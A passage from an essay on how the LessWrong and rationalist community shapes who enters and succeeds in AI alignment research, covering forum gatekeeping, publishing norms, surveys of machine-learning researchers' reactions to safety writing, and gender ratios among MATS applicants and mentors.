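Anyone who writes regularly on LessWrong becomes known to its readers. Alex Turner was already posting there when Habryka's fund gave him a grant for his thesis. Turner may well have been the best candidate, but an equally good student who had published only at machine-learning conferences might not have heard of the fund, and its grantmakers would not have known him.

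This isn't necessarily unfair or inefficient. Chan says that Berkeley expects first-round reviewers for its AI doctorate to spend only about ten minutes on each application. The anonymous researcher with the 60 ratings concluded that they were bad at spotting great people from a single meeting. A year of somebody's posts, with other people's objections and the author's replies, contains much more information than a ten-minute review or a single meeting. Posting also gives a chance to people without a degree or a well-known supervisor.

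Researchers have other good reasons to post quickly. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time newer AI systems are out. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AI to match people within two years may feel they can't spend time writing. Peer review in machine learning is also in a poor state. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and so many academics have used ChatGPT to do it that ICML, one of the main conferences, published a statement condemning the practice. Most machine-learning researchers now post their papers online before any review, and alignment researchers differ mainly in also having their own forum.

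The Alignment Forum favours its regulars, though. To join, people must earn the trust of existing members, which they can do by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say a job in alignment isn't enough. Forum posts are also shorter than papers, so a regular can build a long public record quickly. Kirchner and colleagues found that most researchers had written fewer than five articles, while six had written more than 60. Five of those six were well known on the Alignment Forum, and the other was the roboticist Sergey Levine.

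In 2023, David Krueger listed on LessWrong the reasons that alignment researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. Some said they were too busy, some said they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and others said everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. This last group won't hear from people in other fields, such as statistics, who may have already solved their problems.

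Some alignment researchers have similar worries. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that some of the researchers said a few prominent thinkers had too much influence, while others feared that the field rewarded communicating well more than making progress. AE Studio used a language model to condense the written comments, so it's hard to know how many people made these complaints.

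If this is right, it affects how far we can trust any claim about the quality of HPMOR's readers. The people who judge alignment research, as employers, funders or advisers to a survey, have often read the same essays as the people who do it. They may rate a fellow reader's work highly because it is good, or because it starts from assumptions they share. Transformer cites a paper that compares recent research on deceptive AI with the work of researchers who claimed 50 years ago to have taught apes language. The paper treats deceptive AI as a serious risk, but warns that researchers in a close community who already expect AI to misbehave may read too much into ambiguous results.

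A sceptical outsider could judge a mix of work by readers and non-readers, with names and forum jargon removed. If the outsider also preferred the readers' work, we could be more confident that the readers really were better. An outsider might miss the point of some good theoretical work, so several judges from different fields would be best.

### Who stayed away?

Open Philanthropy counted ten of the 34 items in its 2020 survey as rationalist or close to it. For each item, it calculated the share of respondents who felt positive about it, out of those who reported a positive or negative feeling. Many items got 100%, but the rationalist ones tended to score lower, even when respondents said those items had done a lot of good overall. Some rationalist organisations and writings still scored highly, and one may have scored badly only because few people had an opinion about it. The lowest score,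 17%, went to an item with no rationalist connection.

This is weak evidence about deterrence, because the respondents had all stayed. Some of their dislike may also have come from working with the organisations rather than from reading. But if people who did well in this world disliked parts of it, some of those who left early probably disliked it more.

Vael Gates and Collin Burns came closer to testing what puts outsiders off. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), they asked randomly chosen authors from three large machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

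Participants gave the highest ratings to "More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. They gave the lowest to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power could end civilisation, and rated an essay by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy just above it. In their comments, they often said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see experimental evidence, and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns said that they themselves liked Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces, as effective altruists generally do.

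They didn't include anything by Yudkowsky. It's a fairly safe guess that these participants would have rated him low as well, because he isn't a machine-learning researcher and the Sequences have a lot of philosophy and almost no experiments with AI systems.

Participants all read the pieces in the same order and could see who had written them. A commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* suspected that they were responding largely to status, and that the same argument might seem deep from a famous researcher and speculative from someone they had never heard of. The commenter proposed repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status was important but doubted they would have the money or the participants to test it.

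Another objection was that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't claim that AI could wipe out humanity. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and carry on as before. Gates and Burns didn't ask whether any of the pieces changed people's minds, so their ratings can't test that guess. A book that converts one researcher and annoys the other 27 could do more for the field than a book that all 28 enjoy and forget. HPMOR might be the first kind, since people react to it so differently.

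Most machine-learning researchers may never have read enough of the writings to be put off. The 2025 survey asked 111 experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. For coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, the figure was 77%. Yet 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about 10% of recipients answered the survey, and they were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Even so, the results look more like a failure to reach researchers than a failure to persuade them.

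Researchers can still keep away from a community they know only by reputation. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some of the ideas popular there lead established academics to conclude that its users are on "mount stupid", the stage at which people know very little and feel most certain. An essay that recruits a student may also put off the professor who would have supervised her. Supervisors are already scarce, so the field could lose several students for each professor who stays away.

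Young people can also decide that they aren't good enough. The organiser of Chan's first CFAR workshop, in 2015, told him that he probably wasn't good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. He carried on, but he has since met people who gave up after one rejection from a training programme, or were too scared to apply for anything after one bad conversation with a leading researcher. Many fields have this problem, but it may be worse in one that people think is only for geniuses. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose eleven-year-old hero out-thinks the adults around him, may reinforce that impression. AE Studio found that both alignment researchers and effective altruists overestimated how highly the rest of their community valued intelligence, the effective altruists by a factor of about 2.5.

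Men outnumbered women almost nine to one among the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey. Most were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative. One commenter, who had abandoned the survey because it was long and asked about things that didn't interest them, doubted the quality of the sample because they expected it to be mostly junior people who weren't very involved and didn't value their time highly. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

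That addresses the point about seniority, but AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. A woman who worked on alignment in a university lab and avoided LessWrong because she disliked it would probably never have seen the survey. The sample therefore leaves out many of the people who could tell us whether the culture around the writings puts women off.

MATS replied with its own figures, which come from applications and admissions instead of a survey:

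| Group | Men per woman | Women |
|---|---|---|
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | 12 | 8% |
| Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, 2024 | about 9 | 10% |
| MATS applicants, winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 18% |
| MATS participants, winter 2023–24 | 4 | 20% |
| MATS applicants, summer 2024 | 2.6 | 28% |
| Effective altruists in AE Studio's survey, 2024 | about 2 | 33% |

Much of the imbalance probably comes from what people studied. Another commenter put the share of men in software engineering and in physics at about 80%, or four men for every woman, the same ratio as among the MATS participants. The mentors and AE Studio's researchers included a higher share of men. Most of the mentors had entered the field earlier, when LessWrong was a more common way in, so the writings could have contributed. But senior people in computing are disproportionately men anyway, and none of these figures separates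 people who had read Yudkowsky from people who hadn't.

The share of women among MATS applicants rose by ten percentage points from one cohort to the next, about a year after AI risk became front-page news. Perhaps the publicity reached women whom LessWrong had not, or perhaps MATS advertised in different places. MATS could find out by asking applicants where they first heard about alignment and comparing men's and women's answers.
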